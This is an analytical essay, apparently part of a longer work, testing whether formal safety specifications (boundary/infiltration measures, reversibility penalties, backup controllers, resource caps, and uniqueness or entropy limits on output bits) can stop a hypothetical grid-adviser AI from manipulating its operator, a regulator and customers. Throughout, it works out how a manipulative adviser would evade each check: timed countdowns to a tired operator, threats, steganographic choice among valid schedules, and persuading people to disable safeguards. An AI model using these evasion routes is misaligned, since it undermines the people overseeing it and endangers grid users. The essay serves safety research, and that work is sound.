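φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Mut is conditional mutual information: the number of bits that the environment now would tell you about the operator's next inner state and action, if you already knew their present inner state, action and perceptions. Agg combines these numbers over time, for example by taking the average or the maximum. There is a matching measure, exfiltration, for information that leaves the person without passing through their actions, as it would if somebody could read their mind.

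*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration, which is above zero when something outside a person helps to predict what their brain does next in a way their senses don't account for. An odourless gas that makes an operator suggestible would count, as would an electrode in the operator's brain.

The result also depends on φ, which somebody has to choose. If the electrode gave the same pulse in every history that φ includes, it would score zero, because a constant carries no information. So φ has to include histories both with and without the interference.

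### A message that comes in through the eyes

Now suppose the adviser sends its request at four in the morning, with the countdown, to an operator near the end of a double shift.

1. The request appears on the screen, which is part of E. The operator hasn't looked yet, so the screen has no effect on their next thought.
2. The operator looks. The text is now in P, because their eyes have registered it.
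3. The operator comes to believe that the check is faulty and that there is no time to ask anyone. V has changed, but P and the earlier V account for the change. If you know what the operator saw and how tired they were, knowing what was on the screen adds nothing.
4. The operator switches off the check. This is a change in A, and the operator's state of mind accounts for it.

The probability of (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) given (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) is the same as its probability given only (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ), so the mutual information is zero at every step, and so are its average and maximum. The calculation does not depend on the wording of the message, so a lie, a threat or flattery would also score zero, as long as the operator read it.

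Lakin's example of legitimate influence is light that reaches your eyes, which then send signals to your brain. A manipulative message takes the same route, so the infiltration measure doesn't count it as a violation of the mind's boundary, although Lakin describes manipulation as one. The adviser could also learn when the operator reasons worst by reading a year of their typed replies. The exfiltration measure wouldn't count this either, because typing is an action.

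A commenter on Lakin's post argued, in computer security terms, that knowing an attacker can reach you only through known routes doesn't help much if those routes are enough for an attack to succeed. The commenter thought the only responsible course for a human facing a superintelligent environment might be to take in nothing for a very long time. Lakin agreed with the objection and hoped that a later proposal would address it.

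One could instead count all the information that flows from the adviser to the operator, including through the senses. Suppose a transformer has a 50% chance of overheating each day. The adviser warns the operator whenever it overheats, and the operator reduces the load only when warned. The warning then carries one bit of information about what the operator will do. Suppose also that the adviser asks the operator to switch off the check on half of all nights, and that the operator complies 5% of the time and never switches it off unasked. That request carries about 0.025 bits. By this measure, the useful warning has roughly forty times as much influence as the dangerous request, because the operator always acts on the warning. Any limit tight enough to block the request would therefore also block the warning, and a limit of zero would forbid every message that influences anyone.

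Where the modellers draw the boundary also matters. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind's boundary is nested and sometimes extends to objects in the person's surroundings. For an operator who knows the state of the grid only from a screen, the screen is a fairly good candidate. If the modellers put the screen inside the operator's mind, then the adviser writes directly into V and every weather report is an infiltration. If they draw one boundary around the whole control room, including the adviser, none of the adviser's messages to the operator cross it.

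Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary if each opened up by following its own *decision rule*, which describes how its state and perceptions lead to its next state and action. Critch stresses that a decision rule is a good fit if it predicts what the organism does, whether or not the organism decides well. An accurate rule for the operator would therefore include their tendency to give in to countdowns at four in the morning. When the adviser exploits this tendency, the operator is still following the rule, so by this test the adviser has not violated the operator's boundary.

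Elsewhere Critch asks for a stronger standard. He recommends the Belmont Report, an American statement of how scientists must treat the people they study, as a model of how a powerful non-human institution should respect human autonomy. The report's principles require researchers to get informed and voluntary consent. Limiting influence to what a person sees would not by itself meet that requirement.

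### Breaches as prediction errors

Dalrymple gave a different definition in January 2024, in the discussion under Lakin's post on membranes. It involves two models of a person. In the boundary model, the surroundings affect the person only through the usual channels. The augmented model has the same variables, but lets anything outside affect anything inside directly. An AI system breaches the boundary if its action makes the boundary model worse at predicting than the augmented model, by more than it would have been without the action. In symbols:

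excess = error of the boundary model − error of the augmented model

An action is a breach if the excess is larger with the action than without it.

The difference between the two models' average errors equals Critch's measure of infiltration if both models use the exact physical variables, each is the best of its kind, and the modellers score them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under those conditions, the average error of the boundary model is the uncertainty about (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) given V, A and P, and the average error of the augmented model is the uncertainty that remains when E is also known. The difference is by definition the conditional mutual information, which is how Critch measures infiltration. A message on a screen therefore adds nothing to it.

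The abstractness of Dalrymple's model can make a difference. The model contains things like "heard a noise" and "is annoyed", but leaves out individual neurons. An explosion that deafens someone breaks such a model, because hearing a noise doesn't normally cause deafness. Dalrymple says that ordinary speech doesn't breach a boundary, but that a sound does if it causes damage or falls outside the model's normal operating conditions. He includes certain *superstimuli* among these, meaning stimuli far more intense or compelling than those people usually meet.

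Someone then has to decide how abstract the model should be. If its perception variable records every word of the adviser's message, the boundary model can predict the operator's response well and there is no breach. If the variable records only that a recommendation arrived, only the augmented model can use the wording to predict the response, so the excess rises. But an honest list of the check's eleven failures would raise the excess as readily as the countdown would.

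Dalrymple gave this definition in answer to a commenter who had asked whether seven actions would pierce someone's membrane.

| What someone does to you | Breach? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks, which distracts you | Probably not | Speech is part of the usual flow of information through the senses |
| Destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | Food and water need separate goals in the specification |
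| Withholds a cure when you are dying | Definitely not | Failing to help is not a counterfactual effect |
| Encases your house in concrete while you are in it | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
| Gives you free food that you would have bought anyway | Probably not | You have the usual control over whether to accept |
| Offers you a bad trade, knowing you will accept because of an advertisement you just saw | Definitely not | Exploiting a tendency is no breach if nobody has counterfactually corrupted it |
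| Shows you the advertisement too | Maybe | It depends on whether the model of typical human interactions predicts the advertisement's effect |

The bad trade is uncomfortably close to the message at four in the morning, where the adviser uses the operator's tiredness and people's tendency to hurry when they see a countdown, though it caused neither. The answer about concrete is also less reassuring than it seems, because Dalrymple adds that more concrete would make no difference to someone who was already a prisoner. In the same way, an operator who already did whatever the adviser recommended would be perfectly predictable, so another bad recommendation would add no error.

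Dalrymple qualifies his "maybe" by conceding a weak point in the whole concept. An advertisement that affects people as advertisements usually do is not a breach, but he thinks the usual patterns in advertising are already pretty bad. He says a specification needs additional criteria against psychological harm, including superpersuasion, which is persuasion far beyond human ability. He mentions forbidding superhuman systems to communicate with people and adding a formal criterion for deception, and he asks for more proposals.

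Unprecedented superstimuli are still forbidden, but it isn't clear that a dangerous AI persuader would have to be one. A model of people based on human conversation would have underestimated the effect of the AI that beat the expert debaters. But that AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims, so a model that included the number of claims per conversation might have predicted its effect quite well. If so, the AI exposed people to an unusually large amount of an ordinary stimulus.

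What counts as unprecedented also changes. When hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, being flattered by one for an afternoon becomes typical. Modellers who keep their model of people up to date will gradually stop counting such interactions as breaches. If they freeze the model at an earlier date instead, its error will also grow for harmless new experiences.

### Whether any precise membrane could work

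Another commenter under Lakin's post argued that for any precise definition of a membrane, it should be fairly easy either to list ways of torturing or destroying someone without piercing it or to show that the definition is unworkable. For example, you could try to be safe from everything by declaring the whole American state you live in to be your membrane. But other people live there and would constantly pierce it, so everyone would need some theory of implied consent, and the membrane itself would serve no purpose. The commenter suspected that Lakin wrote about membranes in general because any specific definition would fail under scrutiny.

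One reply in the thread pointed out that nobody had shown this for every possible membrane. That is true, and the objection is only a prediction about future definitions. The same reply suggested that a workable theory might have to combine many overlapping membranes, with most of the weight on individual people. But someone in the thread also conjectured that something close to the objection will eventually be proved, namely that a condition stated only in terms of the membrane, with no reference to what is inside, will almost always either let an adversary damage the inside or be so strict that the condition itself does damage.

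The thread's most telling example for persuasion is a virus. Viruses generally enter a cell because the cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, rather than by tearing the membrane. It is then hard to distinguish a virus from a nutrient without mentioning what the cell prefers. A defender of Critch's approach could answer that the virus stops the cell from functioning as a decision-maker and the nutrient doesn't. That seems right for cells, but persuasion can do a lot of harm through people whose ability to decide is intact. The operator who is persuaded to switch off the check still makes good decisions the next day.

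Other objections describe harms that don't cross a boundary. Somebody who wants to hurt Steve could secretly create minds that Steve would care about and torture them, and nothing would enter Steve's membrane. In the discussion of Lakin's compilation, a commenter imagined an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Lakin replied that if the system had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But that is a rule about promises, which someone would still have to restate in terms of boundaries.

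Consent causes a different problem. Dalrymple points out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin unless it understood that the patient had agreed. He credits Critch with the idea of "boundary protocols" that would handle such cases, but says he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Even a finished protocol could make persuasion more dangerous, because if an AI system needs permission to cross a boundary, the obvious way to cross is to talk people into giving permission.

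### Propaganda and self-defence

Sceptics doubt that a boundary could rule out propaganda. Honesty may be a kind of boundary, but it is much fuzzier and weaker than skin. Defenders of the idea reply that people have the power to resist propaganda in a way they can't resist a knife. They make an exception for someone who could scan your brain, simulate it, and search for the words that would produce the response they wanted. Lakin, also discussing brain scans, says that other people are sovereign from your point of view only to the extent that you can't see inside them.

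The trials of AI persuasion give some support to each side. In the petition studies, the chatbots failed to persuade most people, but they persuaded a sizeable minority without using brain scans.

If people can resist, perhaps they should learn to resist better. One participant in the discussion of membranes argued that if someone's talking distracts you, the best answer is usually to become less distractible. It is hard to know where other people's boundaries are, and if everyone may declare their own, people can use them to extort concessions. The same participant made an exception for someone blowing an air horn in your ear, since society sensibly blames the person blowing it.

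In *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), Lakin lists three ways to prevent a stabbing: reducing the number of threats, keeping threats away from the victims, and making the victims better at defending themselves. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares the third to raising a child who can cope outdoors instead of keeping the child indoors all day, and gives the example of an AI assistant that filters out manipulation.

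The best evidence for this approach is probably the experiment in which Smith and colleagues labelled a chatbot's manipulative tactics. But the researchers knew the chatbot's hidden aim, and an assistant in the control room wouldn't know the adviser's. The assistant would also need its own specification, because it would be another AI system that writes to the operator or edits what they read. Self-defence also gives the verifier nothing to check about the adviser, which has complied with its specification even if the operator's training fails one night.

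Gabriel Alfour is much less hopeful about human defences. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written debate with Dalrymple, he argues that people's associations and tastes adapt to whatever they spend time with, and that the brain has almost no protection against this, however intelligent the person is. Dalrymple agrees that such adaptation is part of engaging with anything. Alfour also asks him to imagine today's AI agents with superpersuasion, defined as the ability to talk 90% of people into most actions in under five minutes each. Dalrymple puts the chance that this would give the agents a decisive strategic advantage, roughly enough power to overcome all opposition, at 20% to 60%.

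He has since left ARIA and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), has turned to training AI systems to be wise. If an AI system is good, it won't try to manipulate the operator, but its good character doesn't limit the effects it can have.

### The grid adviser and its three audiences

Unlike the injury specification, a boundary specification would stop the adviser from pumping gas into the control room or, with Dalrymple's definition, from sealing the doors, even if nobody ended up in hospital. It would still count the fall in the stairwell, since hitting a concrete step breaches a person's boundary. The verifier could therefore reject the adviser's request in the operator test, but, as before, only if it had the operator's chance of complying, because the request itself scores zero infiltration. Dalrymple's definition would catch a screen that flashed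 in a way that put the operator in a trance, but almost certainly not a countdown used on a tired person. Coercion would probably pass too. If the adviser threatens to send no schedule for the hospital district, the threat is ordinary speech, and carrying it out is an omission.

The transformer warning passes under both definitions, so boundaries at least don't silence a useful adviser. They let through nearly everything it could write.

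The notes on the two million electricity bills reach people through their eyes, and each note scores zero. The sum and the average are also zero, so a verifier would have nothing to object to. Under Dalrymple's definition, the notes resemble the advertisement, but a sentence about solar panels on a bill is duller than most advertising and even easier to predict, so his "maybe" for the advertisement would most likely become a "no" for the notes.

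To protect the regulator, the modellers would have to draw a boundary around an institution. Dalrymple agrees that nations and institutions may have boundaries worth protecting to some degree. The regulator's perceptions would be the reports and evidence it receives, and its actions would be its rulings. If the adviser broke into the regulator's computers and rewrote a draft ruling, that would be infiltration. A quarterly report that emphasises the cost of spare capacity would not be, because it arrives through the channel meant for reports. Unheated homes in the cold winter might not count as a breach either, because Dalrymple lists food, water and a tolerable climate among the things that need their own goals. The modellers could add a goal of keeping homes warm, but the verifier would connect the cold homes to the reports only if the proof covered several years and the model included how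 the regulator makes decisions.

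## Requiring effects to be reversible

Boundary rules permit nearly everything the grid adviser could write, because its words reach the operator through the eyes. A specification could instead let the adviser make only changes that somebody can reverse. An operator who switches off the contingency check can switch it on again, so persuading them to switch it off might do little lasting damage.

The main measures of reversibility come from work on robots that damage things their designers forgot to mention. If engineers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it may break a vase in its way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) looked for a penalty that would discourage such damage without requiring designers to list everything breakable.

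### Relative reachability

Their measure starts with how easily an AI system could get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) := max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

N is the number of steps the journey takes if the system follows policy π, and γ is a discount of at most 1 that makes long journeys count for less. When γ is exactly 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y. Relative reachability then compares the actual state s with a baseline state s′, which is how things would be if the system had done nothing:

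d(s; s′) := average over all states y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

This measure is the average loss of reachability, ignoring gains. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can still return to the baseline, would penalize breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

The choice of baseline can create unwanted incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant has a reason to stop customers eating, because nobody can bring back eaten sushi. If it is a world where the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and simulate what follows from each. But doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when a system is driving a car on a motorway,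 as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. For the grid, "doing nothing" would again have to mean using the old scheduling software.

Suppose the model of the grid represents only whether the check is on and whether a certain transformer is intact, which gives four states. The operator can turn the check on or off at any time, nobody can replace a burnt-out transformer within the period of the proof, and γ is 1. In the baseline, the check is on and the transformer is intact, so all four states are reachable.

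- If the operator switches off the check, all four states are still reachable and d = 0.
- If the transformer burns out, the two states with an intact transformer are lost and d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a multiple of d from the system's reward. They avoid a strict prohibition because it would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A safety specification is stricter than a penalty, so its writers would have to choose a limit on d, such as 0.1. The burnt-out transformer would exceed that limit. The message about the check would count toward the limit only to the extent that it raises the chance of a burnt-out transformer later.

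### Attainable utility preservation

States may be the wrong thing to count, since people care about some of them much more than others. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the system's ability to pursue a set of extra goals:

PENALTY(s, a) := Σ over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the system could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The system's main reward falls by λ × PENALTY / SCALE, where λ sets how cautious it should be and SCALE is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The goals can be random, and in small simulated worlds five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, apparently because damage makes many goals harder to achieve at once. Relative reachability is roughly the special case where each goal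 is to reach one particular state and only losses count.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, because a robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to do almost anything. An adviser whose operator does whatever it recommends has gained power too, but the penalty for this can be small because the formula compares acting now with acting one step later. If the adviser could send its message in five minutes anyway, sending it now hardly changes how well it could pursue the goal of having the check turned off.

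Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness with the off switch. At the discount in their experiments, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 instead of 250 if the robot could still disable it at the next step. They address this by simulating several steps of inaction before comparing, by which time the robot that waited has been shut down. This works less well for the adviser, because after an hour of waiting the operator is still at the desk and no harder to persuade.

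### Recovery by a backup controller

Engineers already build a practical kind of reversibility into aircraft. In a *Simplex architecture*, a capable but unverified controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches control to a backup controller when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

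The usual design needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at every step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds a plan for what to do afterwards.
3. A decision module checks that the command and the plan together keep the machine within its limits for ever, whatever happens within a modelled set of disturbances.
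4. If they pass, the module stores the plan and carries out the command. If they fail, it carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

A command u is *recoverable* in state x if a safe plan exists from every next state f(x, u, w), where f is the model of the machine and w is any allowed disturbance. If the machine starts with a safe plan, it always has one, even when both controllers are faulty. This guarantee assumes that f is accurate. In a simulation, imperfect neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle and the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

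*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this design because the verifier would need to check only a few steps ahead, and because recoverability is easier to specify than safety in general. It lists electricity grids among the good uses for guaranteed-safe AI. It lists chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do among the poor uses, so the grid adviser belongs in both lists.

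### What undoing a message would involve

Suppose the operator switches off the check at 2:15 p.m. because of the adviser's message. At 2:40 an engineer explains that the check was fine, and at 2:45 the operator switches it back on. This restores the physical state, but the operator may still half believe that the check is unreliable and might be quicker to switch it off next time. At 2:20, the operator had also phoned a neighbouring control room and recommended switching off the check there. Even completely restoring both the switch and the operator's belief would not undo that call.

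People who build AI agents disagree about how to classify messages. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 software tools by how far anyone can reverse their effects. They say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without another person's help, and a change that no outsider has seen or acted on. They put any message intended for outsiders, honest or not, in the least reversible class, even if the sender can delete it. They also show that restoring a state can itself do harm. In one case, removing a database table that an agent had added made the database look as it did at the start, but erased a row added since.

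*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent email as "compensable" because the agent can send a correction. It classifies an AI agent's own beliefs as fully reversible because a program can cut the latest text from the agent's context, but nobody can remove what an operator has read from the operator's memory. Whether a correction is adequate compensation depends on how well people respond to corrections, and psychologists have a good deal of evidence about that.

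### The continued influence effect

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment, in which people read about a warehouse fire that a report blames on carelessly stored flammable liquids. Some of them later read that the liquids did not cause it. When asked what could have caused the explosions, these people still tend to mention the liquids, although they remember the details of the story well. On average they rely on the false cause less than people who saw no correction, but often more than people who never read about the liquids. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

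Estimates of how much influence misinformation keeps after a correction vary a lot. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections reduced the influence of misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations and left 0.75 to 1.06 in place. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

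A later meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracín, seemed to show that corrections of scientific misinformation don't work, with an average effect of 0.11 that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to averaging how far corrections moved people with how much of the misinformation's effect was left, entered as a negative number. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, counted as negative, gives an effect of zero.

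Simmons's separate figures are 0.48 for the correction and 0.39 for what persisted. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the pooling, partly because most of the experiments had measured only one of the two quantities. They also report that corrections help, by 0.39. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies are so different. The averages support the claim that corrections usually work in part, but probably not any particular fraction.

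Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. An adviser that the operator has trusted for a year could easily meet all three conditions. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, so the adviser might be best placed to correct its own messages, but that helps little if it is trying to mislead.

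The strongest evidence that such effects can be reversed comes from a study of AI persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below its starting level.

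This shows that a good correction can remove a false belief, at least when it comes immediately and from someone who knows exactly what was false. An operator might get such a correction if an engineer happened to read the message. But a correction that goes too far doesn't restore the earlier state. An operator who ends up trusting the adviser less than before the message might ignore its next warning about a transformer.

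### Beliefs inside and outside the model

In the small model of the grid, the message about the check scored zero. A lie or a threat would also have scored zero, because the model had no variable for the operator's beliefs. A verifier using that model would certify a manipulative message as fully reversible once the operator could reach the switch.

The obvious fix is to add a third fact, whether the operator trusts the check, which makes eight states. In the baseline, the operator trusts it. Suppose the check works, the adviser's misleading message destroys that trust, and there is a 60% chance of ever restoring it. The four states with a trusting operator are now reachable with probability 0.6 instead of 1, so d = 4 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.2. This exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the message is blocked.

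On another day the check really is faulty, and the adviser shows the operator good evidence of this. Restoring the operator's trust in the check would now require a lie that contradicts this evidence, so suppose the chance of success is only 10%. Then d = 4 × 0.9 / 8 = 0.45. The honest message scores worse than the manipulation, with more than twice its d, because the operator understood the evidence. A limit on d low enough to block the misleading message would therefore also block most successful teaching.

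Another problem with the formula is that it rates a more persuasive adviser's messages as more reversible. R uses the best policy available to the system, even if that policy involves lying, and a more persuasive adviser could more easily restore any belief it had changed. An adviser that could persuade anyone of anything would score zero for every message. The modellers could count only honest corrections, but then the specification would need a definition of honesty.

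Attainable utility preservation doesn't separate teaching from manipulation either, since it counts all changes in ability, good or bad. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The penalty could favor a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. They conclude that a measure of impact also needs some notion of value. For beliefs, that again means deciding which changes are bad.

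Penalizing irreversible effects instead of limiting them would let the adviser teach a lesson whose value outweighs the penalty. But it could also make manipulation worthwhile for the adviser. If the adviser is rewarded for cheap schedules and a check blocks some of the cheapest, it may gain more reward by manipulating people into removing the check than it loses to the penalty.

### Limiting what a misled operator can break

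A defender of reversibility could deliberately leave beliefs out of the model and require only that the grid can recover from anything a misled operator does. In the backup design, the disturbance w would then include the operator switching off the check at any moment. The adviser could write anything, but it could run only schedules from which the backup controller could recover the grid with the check off.

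This improves the operator test. With an operator who always complies, the message added 10⁻³ to the probability of injury, against a limit of 10⁻⁴. If the backup controller prevented 95% of those injuries, the message would add only 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the proof could succeed. Weather reports would pass too, and nobody would need to know how persuasive the adviser is. The schedule would be more expensive, however, because it would always need enough slack for an operator who might do something foolish.

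Requiring reversibility works only if the operator cannot switch off the backup controller. An adviser that can persuade someone to switch off the check can try to persuade them to switch off the backup too, and if w includes that possibility, there may be no recoverable schedule. The designers could lock the operator out, but an override is useful when an automatic controller goes wrong. The neighbouring control room that took the operator's advice at 2:20 may not have such a backup.

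The regulator is a harder case. It can reverse its decision to halve the required spare capacity with another ruling, so a model that contains only the rule would classify the change as reversible. But by then, owners may have closed power stations that depended on the old requirement, and building new ones takes years. The adviser also has nothing to retract, because every sentence in its reports was accurate.

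The backup controller also needs spare capacity. On a cold evening after the closures, its only safe plan might be to cut off supply to part of the city. That plan would keep every line within its limits, so the adviser's schedules would still count as recoverable. If the specification also required keeping homes supplied, the verifier would start rejecting schedules only that evening, long after the reports that led to the shortage.

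## Limiting resources and the amount the system may say

A backup controller limits the damage a misled operator can do. A specification could also limit the adviser directly, by capping the energy, money, computing power or audience it may use. Such caps are easy to state, and a verifier only has to check that the total used stays below the cap.

### Caps on energy, money, computing and reach

Suppose the grid adviser must run on one server, may not spend money, and may use only a few kilowatts for its own computers. (The power cap has to exclude the electricity it schedules, because its job is to direct gigawatts.) Under these limits, the adviser couldn't hire anyone, buy advertising or run thousands of copies of itself on rented machines.

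Limits on a system's resources hardly affect what it can achieve by writing, because they leave out the resources of the people who act for it. Asking the operator to switch off the contingency check takes about as much computing as a weather report, and the operator then switches it off. If the regulator halves the required spare capacity, the owners of power stations close them at their own expense, and none of that money passes through the adviser. In the petition trials, most of the cost of an extra signature would have gone on getting people to take part, but the adviser doesn't have to recruit its readers, who are already at work. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the same route for an AI system sealed in a room, which can affect the outside world only by making its operator "its agent", knowingly or not.

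If the modellers counted what other people spend because of a message, an honest recommendation to build a £200 million power line would use up £200 million of the adviser's budget, while the request to switch off the check would use almost none of it until a line failed. The model would also have to predict what people would have spent without the message, which brings back the problem of modelling people.

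A cap on how many people the system may write to works better, at least for the notes on electricity bills. If the adviser changes one mind in a hundred, limiting it to 1,000 of its two million customers a year means it changes 10 minds instead of 20,000. But then it can't warn all two million about a planned power cut. The cap also doesn't protect the operator, who is a single reader, and does very little to protect the regulator, where a handful of officials read the reports.

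### A proof that only one answer is correct

To persuade anyone, the adviser needs to convey information more than it needs money, because its output must depend in some way on what it wants. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a limit on that information. Critics had worried about *steganography*, the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary. If many schedules are equally good, the adviser could encode a message in its choice among them, and the verifier would still pass any of them.

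She proposes requiring two proofs, one that the proposed solution is correct, meaning that it does the job and satisfies the safety specification, and one that it is unique, meaning that no other solution does both. The AI system can then only give the one correct solution or decline, so its influence is at most one bit.

The arithmetic comes from information theory. For a channel without noise, as *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains, the capacity depends only on how many different outputs can come out:

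capacity in bits = log₂(number of possible outputs)

Two possible outputs give one bit of information, and 1,024 give ten. This calculation doesn't require knowing anything about the AI system's goals or intelligence. But the count of outputs has to cover everything the reader can observe, including when the answer arrives, so a careful designer would publish every schedule at the same time of day.

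There is usually more than one workable grid schedule, but people can often write a request that only one schedule satisfies. They could ask for the cheapest schedule that respects every limit, and break ties by a fixed rule, such as preferring the power station with the lower number. The proof then becomes much harder to find, because it has to rule out every alternative instead of checking one schedule.

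Dalrymple, posting as davidad, has described what to do when people can't ensure that only one solution satisfies the specification. Some solutions differ only in trivial ways, such as the order in which a file lists the same items, and a program can sort the items so that only one version remains. If that is too difficult, people could query the solution without seeing all of it, for example by asking only for the next action. For most real problems, though, many solutions satisfy the specification but behave differently, and he would then prove an upper limit on how many there are.

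Even one bit can matter a lot. If the company has no other schedule ready on a cold evening, an adviser that declines can cause a blackout across a city. The limit therefore works best when the old scheduling software is ready to take over, as in the sensible version of the do-nothing baseline.

A uniqueness proof also assumes that the AI system didn't help to write the question. Ammann's 2026 plan for the ARIA programme includes tools for people and AI systems to develop world models and specifications together. An AI system that suggests which costs to count, or which limits to include, influences which schedule is the unique answer. The plan also calls for tools that help people audit specifications by raising edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools seem necessary, but each suggestion is another message from an AI system to a person, and the one-bit limit doesn't apply to it.

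### Ten bits a day

Suppose the verifier can't show that only one schedule is valid each day, but can show that at most 1,024 are. If the adviser may choose freely among them, it can convey up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits a day, or 3,650 bits a year. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of each word from what came before, so a year of choices can carry about as much information as 3,650 characters of English, or about 600 words.

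If the adviser instead chose among 1,024 schedules every five minutes, it could send 2,880 bits a day, or nearly 500 words. Dalrymple suggests that about 2 bits a day might be acceptable. That is enough to choose one of four schedules each day, and adds up to about 120 words a year.

Often there will be too many valid solutions for a limit like that. Ammann therefore proposes a weaker version, which bounds the *entropy* of the AI system's choice. Entropy is the average number of bits by which the choice surprises somebody who already knows how often the system makes each choice:

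H = −Σ over i of pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the probability of choosing schedule i. If the adviser picks all 1,024 schedules equally often, H is 10 bits. If it picks one standard schedule on 99% of days and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest, H falls to about 0.18 bits a day, or 66 bits a year. The adviser keeps its freedom to depart from the standard schedule, and the bound makes it do so rarely.

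However, this limits only the average. On the one day in a hundred when the adviser departs from the standard schedule, its choice carries about 16.6 bits, more than on any day under the free choice. A specification that has to prevent a single terrible day would also need to limit each day's choice.

Entropy can also overstate the adviser's influence. If a public lottery picked the schedule from the 1,024 valid ones, the choice would have 10 bits of entropy, but none of it would come from the adviser. Dalrymple's most general proposal therefore measures how far the AI system's choices depart from the average of all correct behaviour, using a random source that everyone can check. A system that picks each valid schedule equally often scores zero, and one that always picks the same schedule scores 10 bits. He says he hasn't worked out all the details. One commenter guessed that, for text,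 a practical version might limit the leak to about a bit per sentence. At that rate, a thousand sentences would still leak about a thousand bits.

### What a bit count says about influence

Limiting the number of bits an AI system can send limits how many different things it can say, but not how much any of them matters. The request "Switch off the contingency check" and the warning "Transformer seven is overheating" both have 32 characters, so a length limit that allows the warning would also allow the request.

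There is one situation in which a count of options gives a real safety guarantee. Suppose N outputs are possible, and one picked at random would lead to an injury with probability p. Since p is the average over all N, no single output can be worse than N times p:

probability of injury under the worst choice ≤ N × p

If the adviser has 1,024 valid schedules and a random one has a 10⁻⁸ chance of injuring someone, then even if the adviser maliciously picks the most dangerous one, the chance of injury is at most about 10⁻⁵. This is below the injury specification's limit of 10⁻⁴. We can calculate this bound without modelling the adviser's motives, but the 10⁻⁸ figure still depends on the world model.

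But the bound weakens quickly when choices can work together. Two days of free choice allow about a million combinations. If a random pair has a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of causing an injury, the limit on the worst pair is about 2%, far above what the specification allows. For ordinary prose, the bound is useless for all but very short messages. At one bit per character, there are roughly four billion likely messages as long as the request about the check. To show that the worst of them has at most a 10⁻⁴ chance of doing harm, we would have to show that a random one has a chance below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

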